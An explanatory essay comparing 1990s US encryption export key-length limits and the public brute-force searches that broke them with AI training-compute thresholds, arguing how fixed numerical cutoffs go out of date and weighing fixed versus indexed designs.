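# How fixed technical thresholds go out of date: encryption key limits and AI training-compute cutoffs

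## What a technical threshold does and how it can go out of date

A technical threshold is a number in a law or regulation that determines which products, companies or activities the rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives American examples. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. Governments have also set thresholds for computing technology. In the 1990s the United States let companies export encryption products freely only if the keys were short, at first 40 bits or less. Since 2023 American and European rules have singled out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the best-known American figure is 10^26 operations. Such thresholds can go out of date because computers get faster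 and methods improve while the text of the rule stays the same.

The encryption limits were export rules, and so was one of the AI thresholds. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, such as a machine, software or technical information, to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now writes the export rules for most commercial technology and decides licence applications.

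### Why regulators choose a number

Instead of setting a numerical threshold, a legislature could forbid the export of encryption that is "too strong", or tell an agency to supervise AI models that are "dangerous", and leave officials and courts to decide case by case what those words cover. Lawyers call such an instruction a standard, as opposed to a rule, whose content is settled in advance. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves it to a later hearing to determine which ones those were.

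The rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to do the studies first. After that it is easier for everyone to apply, since the company and the judge can both consult the list. Kaplow also expects better compliance, because people who can easily find out what the law requires are less likely to break it by mistake or to give up harmless activity out of caution. The rule is written once but saves work each time it is applied, so rules suit conduct that happens often. His example is dry cleaning, where many small shops would otherwise each have to investigate how to dispose of their fluids.

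A numerical threshold leaves little room for interpretation. An exporter can read the key length off a product's specification and know how the law treats the product before building it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a similar case for AI. A developer can estimate the computation from the model's design and the amount of data before training begins, and the company that rents out the computers can confirm the total without seeing either. Tests of what a model can do are far easier to dispute, because the results shift with small changes in the wording of the questions and a developer can pick the tests that suit it. They also require a finished model. Outside checking matters in practice, too. *The California Report* points to an earlier AI policy in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether it covered them and few reported anything.

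The drawback of a numerical threshold is that it stays the same until someone changes it. Officials applying a standard can take new facts into account without anyone amending the law, although their decisions are harder to predict. Kaplow replies that legislatures and agencies can and do revise detailed rules, such as tax codes, and that guidance is worth having even if it lasts only until the next revision. This argument is persuasive where revisions keep pace with the subject, but in computing they may not.

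A second drawback is that the quantity in the rule is seldom the one the regulator cares about. A bank's assets matter to a supervisor mainly because the failure of a large bank would do wide damage, and damage that has not happened yet is hard to measure. The assets are a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. A proxy leads to both over-inclusion, where the rule covers cases it was not meant for, such as a large bank that poses little danger, and under-inclusion, where it misses cases it was meant for, such as a smaller bank whose collapse would spread. Heim and Koessler conclude that the rougher the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. On that view, a rough proxy is a better basis for requiring a report than for refusing an export licence.

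### Keys, computation and weights

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and the key length is the number of bits. A 3-bit key has 8 possible values, a 4-bit key has 16, and an n-bit key has 2^n. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every value until one makes the message readable. This is called a brute-force search, and on average it finds the right key about halfway through.

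A 40-bit key has roughly 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million of them a second needs almost 13 days to try them all, and one that tests a billion a second needs about 18 minutes. Each added bit doubles the work, so doubling the attacker's speed offsets one added bit. Encryption that companies deliberately weakened to meet the US limits became known as export-grade encryption.

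Key length is also a proxy. It sets the most work an attacker could face, but a clever attack may need less. The cipher Triple DES has a 168-bit key but offers only the protection of a 112-bit key because cryptographers know a shortcut.

A current AI model is, roughly, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called model weights. A formula that estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one number and adding another has two weights, while a large language model has billions. In training, a computer runs examples through the formula and adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

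Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at their full rated speed.

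Inference compute and algorithmic efficiency are easy to confuse with training compute. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a request. A model that works through a problem for ten minutes before replying uses more of it than one that replies at once. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a given result requires, so it doubles if a new training method reaches the same test score with half the operations.

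The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file, the accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, as Meta did with Llama 3.3, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep it private and sell access to the model over the internet, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7, a closed-weight model. Under export controls, a government can require a licence before a company sends a private file abroad, but it can't keep a published file in the country because people abroad can already download it.

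Training compute is an indirect measure of danger. More computation tends to lower a model's loss, which is its error on the training task. Lower loss tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but stress that none of these three links is tight, and they call training compute a "very crude proxy". They would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look.

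### Ceilings and triggers

The encryption limits and the AI thresholds work from opposite sides of the line. A key limit is a ceiling: a product at or below it leaves the country freely, and a product with a longer key needs a licence. A compute threshold is a trigger: models below it escape the special duties, and models at or above it come under them. (The US executive order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act both use the words "greater than", but a model that lands exactly on the figure is not a practical concern.)

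A ceiling and a trigger both work by comparison with a number, but they influence designers differently. Under a ceiling, a company that wants foreign sales without paperwork builds its product down to the limit, so the limit determines how much protection its customers get. If the limit goes out of date, those customers bear the consequences. A trigger influences design less, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under it will, with the same methods, end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler count this in favour of the metric, since avoiding the rule puts the developer at a disadvantage and also lowers the risk the rule addresses. When a trigger goes out of date, the problem is mainly that it covers too many developers or the wrong ones.

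### How a number loses its meaning

Officials can keep applying a threshold correctly after it has stopped serving its original purpose. This can happen in three ways, and no single remedy fixes all three.

A ceiling can go out of date when the products it permits become worthless to users. Once an ordinary computer can search all the keys of a permitted encryption product in minutes, the exporter may still sell it freely, but it no longer protects the buyer's messages. The only products that can be sold freely are then ones an informed customer would refuse. The rule still restricts stronger products, which may satisfy an official who wants to read foreign traffic. As computers get faster, the limit has to rise to keep the permitted key equally hard to search.

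A threshold may also stop separating the actors it was meant to separate. Every threshold rests on an assumption about who falls on each side. A low ceiling on key length makes the most sense if a government can search through all the possible keys and a common thief cannot, and cheap computing removes that difference. Falling prices have the same effect on AI training-compute cutoffs. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of one ten times larger at about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and a cutoff meant to cover a few very rich companies would cover many others.

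About 30 publicly available models had passed the EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations by April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028. Its 90% range is 103 to 306, so even the low end is more than three times the 2025 count. The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023, and it includes some models that EU law would not cover because their developers offer them only outside the EU.

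Finally, the quantity in the rule may become a weaker indicator of the quantity that matters, even if it is still measured accurately. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the main run, usually takes around 1% of the main run's computation. Yet improvements made after the main run, including fine-tuning, can raise a model's capability as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while barely changing the official count.

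Training-compute thresholds leave a larger gap by not counting inference compute, which a model uses to produce answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises the possibility that a model trained below a threshold could match models above it if its operator let it compute for longer on each answer, although many of the techniques for doing so reached a plateau. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute regimes and finds that none imposes a duty tied to inference. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between training compute and risk to be gradual. They may still be right about the pace, but gradual change is also the easiest for regulators to overlook.

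### Fixed and indexed thresholds

A fixed threshold is a number that stays the same until someone amends the rule. An indexed threshold changes automatically with some outside measure, as income-tax brackets do when they rise each year with consumer prices. For AI, Heim and Koessler suggest, as an example, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with four times as much compute, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 without anyone amending the rule.

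Indexing deals well with crowding. Kumar and Manning forecast that a median of 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, with little change from year to year. Under a fixed line the number of new models grows every year. (The 165 above is a running total, so it should not be set directly against the yearly figure.)

Indexing does much less about drift, because it changes the threshold's value but not its metric. A training-compute threshold that moves with the largest run still does not count compute used for inference. Indexing can also release models for a poor reason: a model that was worrying when it came out can fall below the threshold a few years later because others have trained larger ones, even though it is no less capable. Companies also lose some predictability, since a competitor's training run can change their legal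 position between planning a model and finishing it.

Before updating a threshold, regulators have to decide which way to move it. The ceiling on short encryption keys needed to rise, but better algorithms give reasons to move a training-compute threshold in either direction. They let developers reach a given capability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also let smaller companies and universities get more out of the computation they can afford, and a lower or even unchanged threshold would put costly duties on many of them, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma and conclude that regulators should keep the power to adjust even an indexed threshold manually. *The California Report* goes further and calls for a way to replace the metric itself.

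Actual laws mix the two designs. The EU's AI Act contains a fixed figure, 10^25, which the European Commission may amend. But that figure helps to identify a category of models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones, and Heim and Koessler read this as a reference to whichever models are the most advanced at the time. If they are right, the category changes as models advance, and the Commission has to update the figure to match. The US export rule of January 2025 made the threshold itself change by tying it to the most advanced model whose weights anyone could download.

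## The 40-bit key limit and the searches that broke it

In the early 1990s American export law treated encryption software as a weapon and put it on the US Munitions List. The State Department had to approve each export, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study for Congress, reports that officials could take as long as they liked, could refuse on very general grounds, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. Goods with both civilian and military uses were on the Commerce Control List, where officials had to decide within 120 days and most sales needed no prior approval. A publisher that sells software through shops and resellers cannot name its final customers in advance, so in practice it needed its product to be on the Commerce list.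 The condition for moving it there was a key of no more than 40 bits.

### The 1992 agreement

The Software Publishers Association (SPA), the trade body of the American PC software industry, negotiated the limit with the NSA. In June 1992 Gilmore (1992), in *PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement*, told a mailing list that the talks had fallen through. He objected that the draft allowed only very short keys, and only ciphers that no outside cryptographer had examined. The two sides reached a deal soon afterwards. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates it to 17 July and attributes the NSA's change of mind to a bill in Congress that would have freed every commercially available encryption program from export controls. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, instead name the parties as the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, which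 owned the approved ciphers. The accounts probably differ only in emphasis, since RSA Data Security's press release from that September, *BSAFE 2.0 Announced* (1992), credits the SPA with pressing for the new procedure.

The approved ciphers were RC2, which encrypts data in blocks, and RC4, which encrypts it as a continuous stream. RSA Data Security kept the workings of both secret. A mass-market program that used either one with a 40-bit key now went to the Commerce list automatically. Garfinkel's news report on the agreement, *NSA allows encryption*, gives the limit as "less than 40 bits", but the conditions that the State Department printed in its newsletter that October allow exactly 40. The program also had to prevent users from altering the encryption. To check this kind of program, the State Department sent the publisher test data and a random key. The publisher encrypted the data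 and returned the result, and the program qualified if the result was correct. The National Research Council points out that the department never put these technical conditions in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

Officials decided case by case on programs that used other ciphers, but by 1996 they generally approved 40-bit products whatever the cipher, and 40 bits had become the practical maximum for ordinary customers abroad. Products made only for banking transactions, however, could use keys of any length, and the State Department generally licensed stronger encryption for the internal use of banks and of American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

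The National Research Council's committee heard from senior officials but could not find "a specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit, and thought it was most likely a political compromise. According to Garfinkel, 40 bits was the most that the NSA would accept.

The closest thing to a review clause was a twice-yearly meeting at which, Reason reports, industry officials could ask the NSA for looser rules. The NSA was free to refuse. American law required periodic review of items on the Commerce list, but not of those on the Munitions List, where stronger encryption remained. Less than a year later, having failed to get looser rules in private, the SPA publicly called for free export of programs as strong as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher. It did so in a June 1993 press release, which Mulivor (1993) forwarded to a mailing list in *SPA Press Release*.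 The association said it had counted 143 foreign encryption products against 133 American ones. The limit for mass-market software stayed at 40 bits.

### Building products down to the limit

RSA Data Security advertised the agreement as a chance to develop "single worldwide versions" of a program. A company could now sell the same encrypted product at home and abroad, but only if the home version's encryption was as weak as the exported version's.

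To keep using DES, IBM designed the Commercial Data Masking Facility (CDMF) in 1992. CDMF leaves the cipher unchanged but weakens the key. It starts with a 64-bit string, of which DES would normally use 56 bits. It encrypts the string with a fixed, publicly known key and mixes the result with the original string. It then sets 24 of the 64 bits to zero, so only 40 can vary. Finally, it encrypts the result with a second fixed key and uses the output as the DES key.

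CDMF gives the customer less protection than plain DES, even though it requires more computation. The keys it produces look like any other DES keys, but it can produce at most 2^40 different ones. An attacker who knows the procedure can run every possible 40-bit value through the last step and try only the resulting keys, which is 65,536 times less work than trying all 2^56 DES keys.

Web browsers had the same problem. Netscape made two versions of its browser, which encrypted orders and card numbers with a protocol called Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). The American version could use a 128-bit RC4 key. The international version's key was also nominally 128 bits long, but only 40 of those bits were secret. The American version was hard enough to get that many Americans used the international one. Diffie and Landau think this domestic effect was a large part of why the controls mattered. Most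 American computer companies made over half their sales abroad, and two versions of a product cost more than one. Foreign customers could also tell from a stronger domestic version that theirs was second best.

### The searches of 1995 and 1997

One machine that tests a million keys a second needs up to 12.7 days to find a 40-bit key. Ten such machines need at most 1.27 days, because each can search a tenth of the keys independently.

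Hal Finney belonged to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers opposed to limits on encryption. In July 1995 he published a recording of an encrypted order to Netscape's online shop, placed under a fictitious name, and invited people to decrypt it. Two searches found the key on the same day, 15 August.

The first search to finish was a test run. Adam Back (1995) explains in *Another SSL breakage* that David Byers in Sweden and Eric Young in Australia wanted to check their software before a larger group effort, so they divided the keys between them. Young searched the whole upper half on ordinary workstations and PCs, at night and at weekends, without finding the key. Byers searched the lower half at 1.5 million keys a second on a MasPar MP-1, a parallel computer with about 16,000 small processors. He had nearly finished when he found the key, after the two had covered about 99.6% of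 all the possibilities.

Damien Doligez, a 27-year-old researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the same key less than two hours later without knowing of the other search. A subscriber using the name That Whispering Wolf forwarded his announcement to a security mailing list as *SSL message broken* (1995). Doligez had written what he called a "quick-and-dirty" program and run it on almost every machine he had access to at INRIA and two Paris colleges, while most of their users were on holiday. Together the machines averaged 850,000 keys a second. A full search at that speed takes 15 days, but he found the key in 8 because it lay almost exactly in the middle of the range.

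| Search | Key found | Machines | Keys per second | Time taken | Share of keys searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byers and Young | 15 August 1995 | One MasPar MP-1 and 65 workstation and PC processors | Up to 1.9 million | About 4 days of MasPar time, plus nights and weekends on the rest | 99.6% |
| Doligez | 15 August 1995 | 112, including a few parallel computers | 850,000 | 8 days | Just over half |
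| Cypherpunks, second challenge | August 1995 | Those of about 200 volunteers | 4.5 million | 31.8 hours | 47% |
| Integrated Computing Engines | December 1995 | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 830,000 | About 8 days | About half |
| Goldberg | 28 January 1997 | About 250 idle workstations | 28 million | 3.5 hours | About a third |

Later accounts of the August searches vary. The announcement mentions about 120 workstations, but Doligez (1995), in *press conf*, a page of answers to journalists, corrects the total to 112 machines. He also complains there that the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* misidentified him as a student at the École Polytechnique. Trei (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, remembers a group effort that took three weeks with about 300 PCs, which matches none of the records from the time.

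People disputed the cost of the search from the first day. Newsbytes (1995) reported that Netscape valued the computing time behind Doligez's search at around $10,000 and concluded that there were cheaper ways to steal a card number. Back answered that a MasPar would find a key in about 100 hours on average, and that many organisations would sell idle time on one for much less than $100 an hour. He offered to do the job for $10,000 and keep the profit. Doligez himself paid nothing because he used idle machines. For comparison, he said that 30 of his institute's fastest workstations, at a little over $10,000 each, could find a new key about every eight days for as long as they lasted.

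Netscape's *key challenge* (1996), a copy of the company's official response, concedes that the search was possible and maintains that 40 bits still protected consumer card payments, because a search cost more than a card number was worth. It also asks customers to help lobby for an end to the export controls. The defence has some merit, since every encrypted session had its own key and a second message would have cost Doligez another eight days. But it depends on the attacker having to pay for computing time at something like Netscape's price, and within months that price was much too high. Integrated Computing Engines, a Massachusetts hardware company, had an MIT student repeat the search on one of its own machines and put the cost at $584 a message, roughly what the purchase price comes to over three years of continuous use. (The National Research Council dates this to January 1996, but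 Weinstein (1995), in *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?*, was already discussing a press report of it in December.)

That August, the cypherpunks took up a second challenge from Finney with the group search that Byers and Young had been preparing for. Clayton's survey of such searches, *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, records that the search took under 32 hours, even though volunteers never reported back on 22% of all possible keys, about a third of those the organisers had handed out.

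People usually cite Ian Goldberg's search, because it was so fast. In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered prizes for breaking messages encrypted with keys of various lengths, with $1,000 for the shortest, 40 bits. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, announced that he had won it in just under three and a half hours. The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle workstations there to test 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate a full search takes 11 hours and an average one five and a half, so he was somewhat lucky to find the key after covering about a third of the possibilities. A Swiss-led group using some 1,200 machines on the internet found it only minutes later.

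### The 1996 estimates

All of these searches used general-purpose computers, which test keys inefficiently. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996), Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues, including Ronald Rivest, the designer of RC4, calculated what an attacker could do with better equipment. A $200 field-programmable gate array (FPGA), an off-the-shelf chip that the buyer can configure with software for one task, could test 30 million DES keys a second, about 1,000 times as many as a PC. A custom chip built only for key search could test 200 million a second and cost $10, although only a well-funded organisation could afford to have one designed.

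| Budget | Equipment | Average time, 40-bit key | Average time, 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | One FPGA on a card | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | 25 FPGAs | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

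Finding a 40-bit key would cost eight cents with FPGAs and a tenth of a cent with custom chips if the equipment ran without pause for three years. Blaze and colleagues concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection". They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. Even the $300 million machine would need 70 days and about $19 million to find each 75-bit key. They recommended 90 bits for new systems, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, or about 13 times in 20 years. Each doubling calls for one more bit of key, so they rounded 13 up to 14 and added it to the 75 to get roughly 90. They also noted that using a long key takes hardly any more computing than using a short one, so saving computing was no reason to limit keys to 40 bits.

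The Business Software Alliance, which represented an industry that wanted longer keys, hired the seven authors, and IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that the report apparently came out of a one-day meeting in Chicago. The chip speeds are for DES, while most exported products used RC4, which takes longer to set up for each new key. Blaze and colleagues allow that such differences could be worth up to about eight bits, a factor of 256, which would turn the five hours on a $400 card into 54 days and the eight cents into about $20. Clayton, looking back in 2001, thought the FPGA speeds optimistic, but only by enough to change the required key length by a couple of bits. Even with these adjustments, a 40-bit key is too weak. But the cheapest attack on the list was still only a calculation when the seven published it, whereas anyone could check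 what Doligez had done.

### Weak from the start

The 40-bit limit was arguably obsolete on the day it was agreed, because the NSA would not have accepted a key it could not already search. Goldberg, however, said in 1997 that faster computers had made the limit obsolete.

There is good evidence for the objection, which critics made at once. Garfinkel's report quotes a policy analyst who warned of a "false sense of security" and a computer-security expert, Eugene Spafford, who inferred that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult and expensive to use or knew how to break what it had approved. The 1996 estimates also support the objection. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a $10 million machine in mid-1992 would have been about five times slower than one in late 1995 and would have found a 40-bit DES key in about 0.025 seconds. Allowing eight extra bits for RC4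 raises the time to about six seconds. Nobody outside the agency knows what it had built, but it could easily have afforded such a machine.

The National Research Council was wary of the general argument that a key must be too short if the NSA approves it, because by that reasoning no agreement on key length could ever satisfy the public. This objection to the logic is fair, but it doesn't show that 40 bits was strong.

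Diffie and Landau think the limit "could hardly have pleased either side". The NSA did give something up in 1992, because an interception system has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, and it cannot do that with a message it hasn't decrypted yet. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit encryption, the NSA would have had trouble choosing what to keep, although it could have read any single message it cared about.

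Computers did get faster, and this mattered for everyone else. Matching Doligez's average speed took about 30 of the newest workstations in his table of machines, but it would have taken over 1,400 of the oldest, which tested 600 keys a second each. A 50 MHz PC in Young's search, a good machine for 1992, tested 3,780 keys a second, so on its own it would have needed more than four and a half years on average to break a 40-bit RC4 key. Diffie and Landau claim that an ordinary PC could already break a 40-bit key in about a month in 1992, which would mean that later gains in speed mattered little, but their figure can't be right for RC4.

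For anyone with access to many machines, though, a search was already feasible in 1992. Garfinkel reported that it would take 100 MIPS-years, or a year's work for a computer that performs 100 million instructions a second. Doligez gave the same figure for his search three years later. The president of RSA Data Security said in 1992 that the most likely threat was engineers using their company's computers at night without permission. Young searched his half of the keys in roughly this way, but with permission. The MasPar MP-1 that found the key had been on sale since 1990.

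The secrecy of RC4, an obstacle unrelated to computing speed, ended between 1992 and 1995. An attacker has to know a cipher to test keys against it, and RC4 was a trade secret when the NSA approved it. By the time of the National Research Council's study, both RC2 and RC4 had appeared on the internet. Doligez could then assemble the cryptographic part of his program by cutting and pasting existing code.

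In his announcement, Doligez wrote that the exportable version of SSL was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break easily and strong enough to resist amateurs. He concluded, "It fails on the second count." The government could read the traffic from the beginning, but the limit stopped keeping everyone else out as cheaper computers, idle networks and a leaked cipher made the encryption easier to break.

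This gave the NSA no reason to raise the limit. The National Research Council judged that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, and a 40-bit limit still did that after August 1995. Foreign customers, however, were left with products that a student could break. Trei, who took part in later key searches, recalls that 40-bit encryption became a laughing stock and that foreign buyers abandoned American products, which gave exporters a stronger case to take to Washington. In 1996 the Council recommended that companies be free to export 56-bit DES and, as Tech Monitor reported, that the threshold be "adjusted upward periodically as technology evolves".

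## The 56-bit key limit and the machine built to defeat it

The cipher that the National Research Council wanted to free for export in 1996 was about twenty years old, and cryptographers had argued over its key length from the start. It had 2^56 possible keys, about 72,000 trillion, and whether that was enough depended on the price of a machine that could search them all.

### The dispute over DES

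In 1974 the National Bureau of Standards, the government laboratory now called NIST, asked for a cipher to protect unclassified federal data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM supplied one, the Bureau published the design for comment on 17 March 1975, and it became a federal standard in 1977.

Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, reasoned that the NSA would not want a national standard it couldn't read, but would be badly embarrassed if it endorsed a weak one and someone noticed. When he saw the published design, he thought the cipher might be sound but have too few keys. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls that he first estimated $650 million for a machine that would find a key in a week. He took the idea to his colleague Martin Hellman, and together they lowered the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take a day.

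Diffie and Hellman's machine would have a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. Together they would test 10^12 keys a second and get through all 2^56 in 20 hours, so the average search would take 10 hours. Diffie and Hellman put the cost of each recovered key at $5,000, which spreads the machine's $20 million price over four or five years of continuous use. They expected cheaper computing to cut the cost per key to $50 within ten years.

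In August 1976, the Bureau invited 20 people from industry, universities and government to a workshop to decide whether anyone could build such a machine. It also wanted the answer because it advised other agencies on export-control limits for computers. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) sets out the objections to Diffie's design. A $10 chip of the day would need 40 microseconds per key instead of one. Only RCA could make a million of the fast chips required, and not for another four or five years. The participants then worked out their own designs.

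| Design | Cost | Ready by | Time to try every key | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million custom chips | $72 million | 1990 | 20 hours | 10–20% |
| Twenty machines with faster circuits, ten search units each | $13.5 million | 1982 | 3 months | 60% |
| A thousand boards of standard chips | $4 million | 1979 | 9 years | 70% |

The report's summary mentions only the machine that finds a key in a day, which it says would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be completed before 1990. That was a fair answer to Diffie and Hellman's claim about current technology. But the second design in the table would have cost less than Diffie and Hellman's machine and found a key every six weeks on average, and the participants thought it more likely than not to work by 1982. It would have been too slow for reading a foreign country's daily traffic, but it might have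 been good enough for a single message worth several million dollars.

Diffie and Hellman proposed a key of 128 to 256 bits. Durrell Hillis, a Motorola engineer, replied that the existing key was about as long as manufacturers could fit on one chip, and that a longer one might delay the standard by a year or two. Others pointed out that users who needed more protection could encrypt twice with different keys. A second workshop followed on the mathematics of the cipher. According to the National Bureau of Standards report on it, one participant thought the machine would cost $200 million, could not be delivered before 1981 and would never be built. Others claimed that the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The general response was that the key was nonetheless long enough for money transfers and company secrets.

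### Wiener's chip

Over the next fifteen years, several people published estimates for a search machine, most of them based on guesses about future chips. In *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), Michael Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian firm Bell-Northern Research, instead used only established technology and designed the chip down to its individual logic gates so that he could price it exactly.

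DES encrypts a block of data in 16 rounds, each of which scrambles the result of the one before. A simple chip runs all 16 rounds for one key on the same circuit before starting the next key. Wiener's design gave each round its own circuit and arranged the circuits like an assembly line, so that they could work on 16 keys at once. Each chip would finish testing one key at every tick of its clock, or 50 million keys a second, and would cost $10.50 to make.

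A million dollars would buy 57,600 of these chips with their boards and cabinets, and the machine would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Developing it would take three people about ten months and cost another $500,000. An earlier published projection was that a million-dollar machine would need nine days to find a key in 1995, so Wiener's design was 60 times faster with 1993 technology. He also addressed an old worry that a machine with so many parts would always be broken, calculating that a part would fail about once in every 270 keys found.

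Spread over five years of continuous use, the machine's million-dollar cost comes to about $80 a key. Diffie and Hellman had expected $50 by 1986, which was close on price but several years too early. Wiener concluded that if breaking DES had ever required the resources of a large government, it no longer did. He recommended Triple DES and had no plans to build the machine.

### A longer key in return for key recovery

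The Clinton administration announced a new export policy on 1 October 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS) put it into effect on 30 December with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. It also let companies export products with DES or anything of equivalent strength, up to 56 bits, if they promised to develop or sell key recovery.

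Key recovery lets someone other than the user obtain the key. Usually, a government-approved company or agency keeps a copy of the key or the information needed to rebuild it. Officials with legal authority can then read the user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The rule exempted products with key recovery from its key-length limit and, after one review, allowed their export to all but seven countries.

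An exporter who wanted to sell ordinary 56-bit products had to submit a business plan, with milestones, for products with recoverable keys. The Bureau checked progress every six months and could withdraw permission. The arrangement was due to end on 31 December 1998, after which the exporter could support existing customers and sell them limited further quantities. Companies that made no such commitment could still use the easier export process only for keys of up to 40 bits.

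Unlike the 40-bit limit, the first 56-bit limit had an expiry date. The date gave companies two years to build key recovery and had nothing to do with computers getting faster. If they built it, key length would no longer matter to the government.

American export law required officials to reconsider some controls when buyers could get comparable goods from other countries. This procedure could have tied the key limit to what was available abroad, but President Clinton's order excluded encryption from it, so the Software Publishers Association's count of foreign products had no legal force. Clinton argued in the order that American exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets.

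### The first two public searches

Four weeks after the rule took effect, RSA Data Security announced the contest in which Goldberg broke a 40-bit key in an afternoon. The company also offered a prize for decrypting a message encrypted with DES. A loose group of volunteers called DESCHALL divided the possible keys among computers on the internet and found the right one on 17 June 1997, after five months. When RSA repeated the DES contest in 1998, another volunteer network, distributed.net, found the key in 39 days.

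| Key found | Searchers | Keys per second | Time | Share of keys searched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 1997 | DESCHALL volunteers | About 1.5 billion on average | 5 months | 25% | Spare computer time |
| February 1998 | distributed.net, up to 22,000 volunteers with over 50,000 processors | About 18 billion on average | 39 days | 85% | Spare computer time |
| 15 July 1998 | Deep Crack, one purpose-built machine | 88 billion | 56 hours | About 25% | Under $250,000 |
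| 19 January 1999 | Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs | 240 billion | Almost 23 hours | About 27% | Deep Crack, plus spare computer time |

The averages for the first two searches follow from the durations and shares that Diffie gives, and the size of the volunteer teams comes from a news release by the publisher O'Reilly. DESCHALL was lucky to find its key after trying a quarter of the possibilities, and distributed.net was unlucky, so the days taken understate the increase in speed between the two searches. The speed rose about twelvefold in eight months, far more than PCs improved in that time, so most of the gain must have come from adding more PCs.

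Diffie had warned the 1976 workshop that machines built for some legitimate purpose might later be used to break codes. He thought this unlikely within ten years but a real prospect within 25. It happened after 21 years, with a network of other people's computers rather than a single machine.

Still, a defender of 56-bit keys could reasonably reply to both searches that a thief or a foreign spy service cannot ask 22,000 strangers to help break a stolen message. Diffie says borrowed computers are fine for winning contests, but professional codebreakers need equipment that nobody else can watch. *Minimal Key Lengths*, the 1996 report he wrote with Blaze and others, had described such equipment, but only on paper. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) reports that American officials were still denying in June of that year that such machines were possible.

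### Deep Crack

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that opposed the export controls, decided in 1997 to settle the question by building one. It worked with two firms, Cryptography Research and Advanced Wireless Technologies, and the machine became known as Deep Crack. EFF entered it in RSA's next contest in July 1998. In its announcement, EFF put the construction time at less than a year and the cost at under $250,000. The search began on a Monday morning and ended 56 hours later. (EFF's *Cracking DES* page dates the win to "Wednesday, July 17", but the 17th was a Friday. The Wednesday was the 15th.)

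Deep Crack consisted of an ordinary PC connected to a large set of custom chips. Rambus, which later bought Cryptography Research, says the machine had about 37,000 search units, 24 to a chip, which together tested about 90 billion keys a second. The PC gave each unit a range of keys to test. At that speed, testing every key would take just over nine days and finding the right one would take about four and a half days on average, so the machine was somewhat lucky to find the contest key as quickly as it did.

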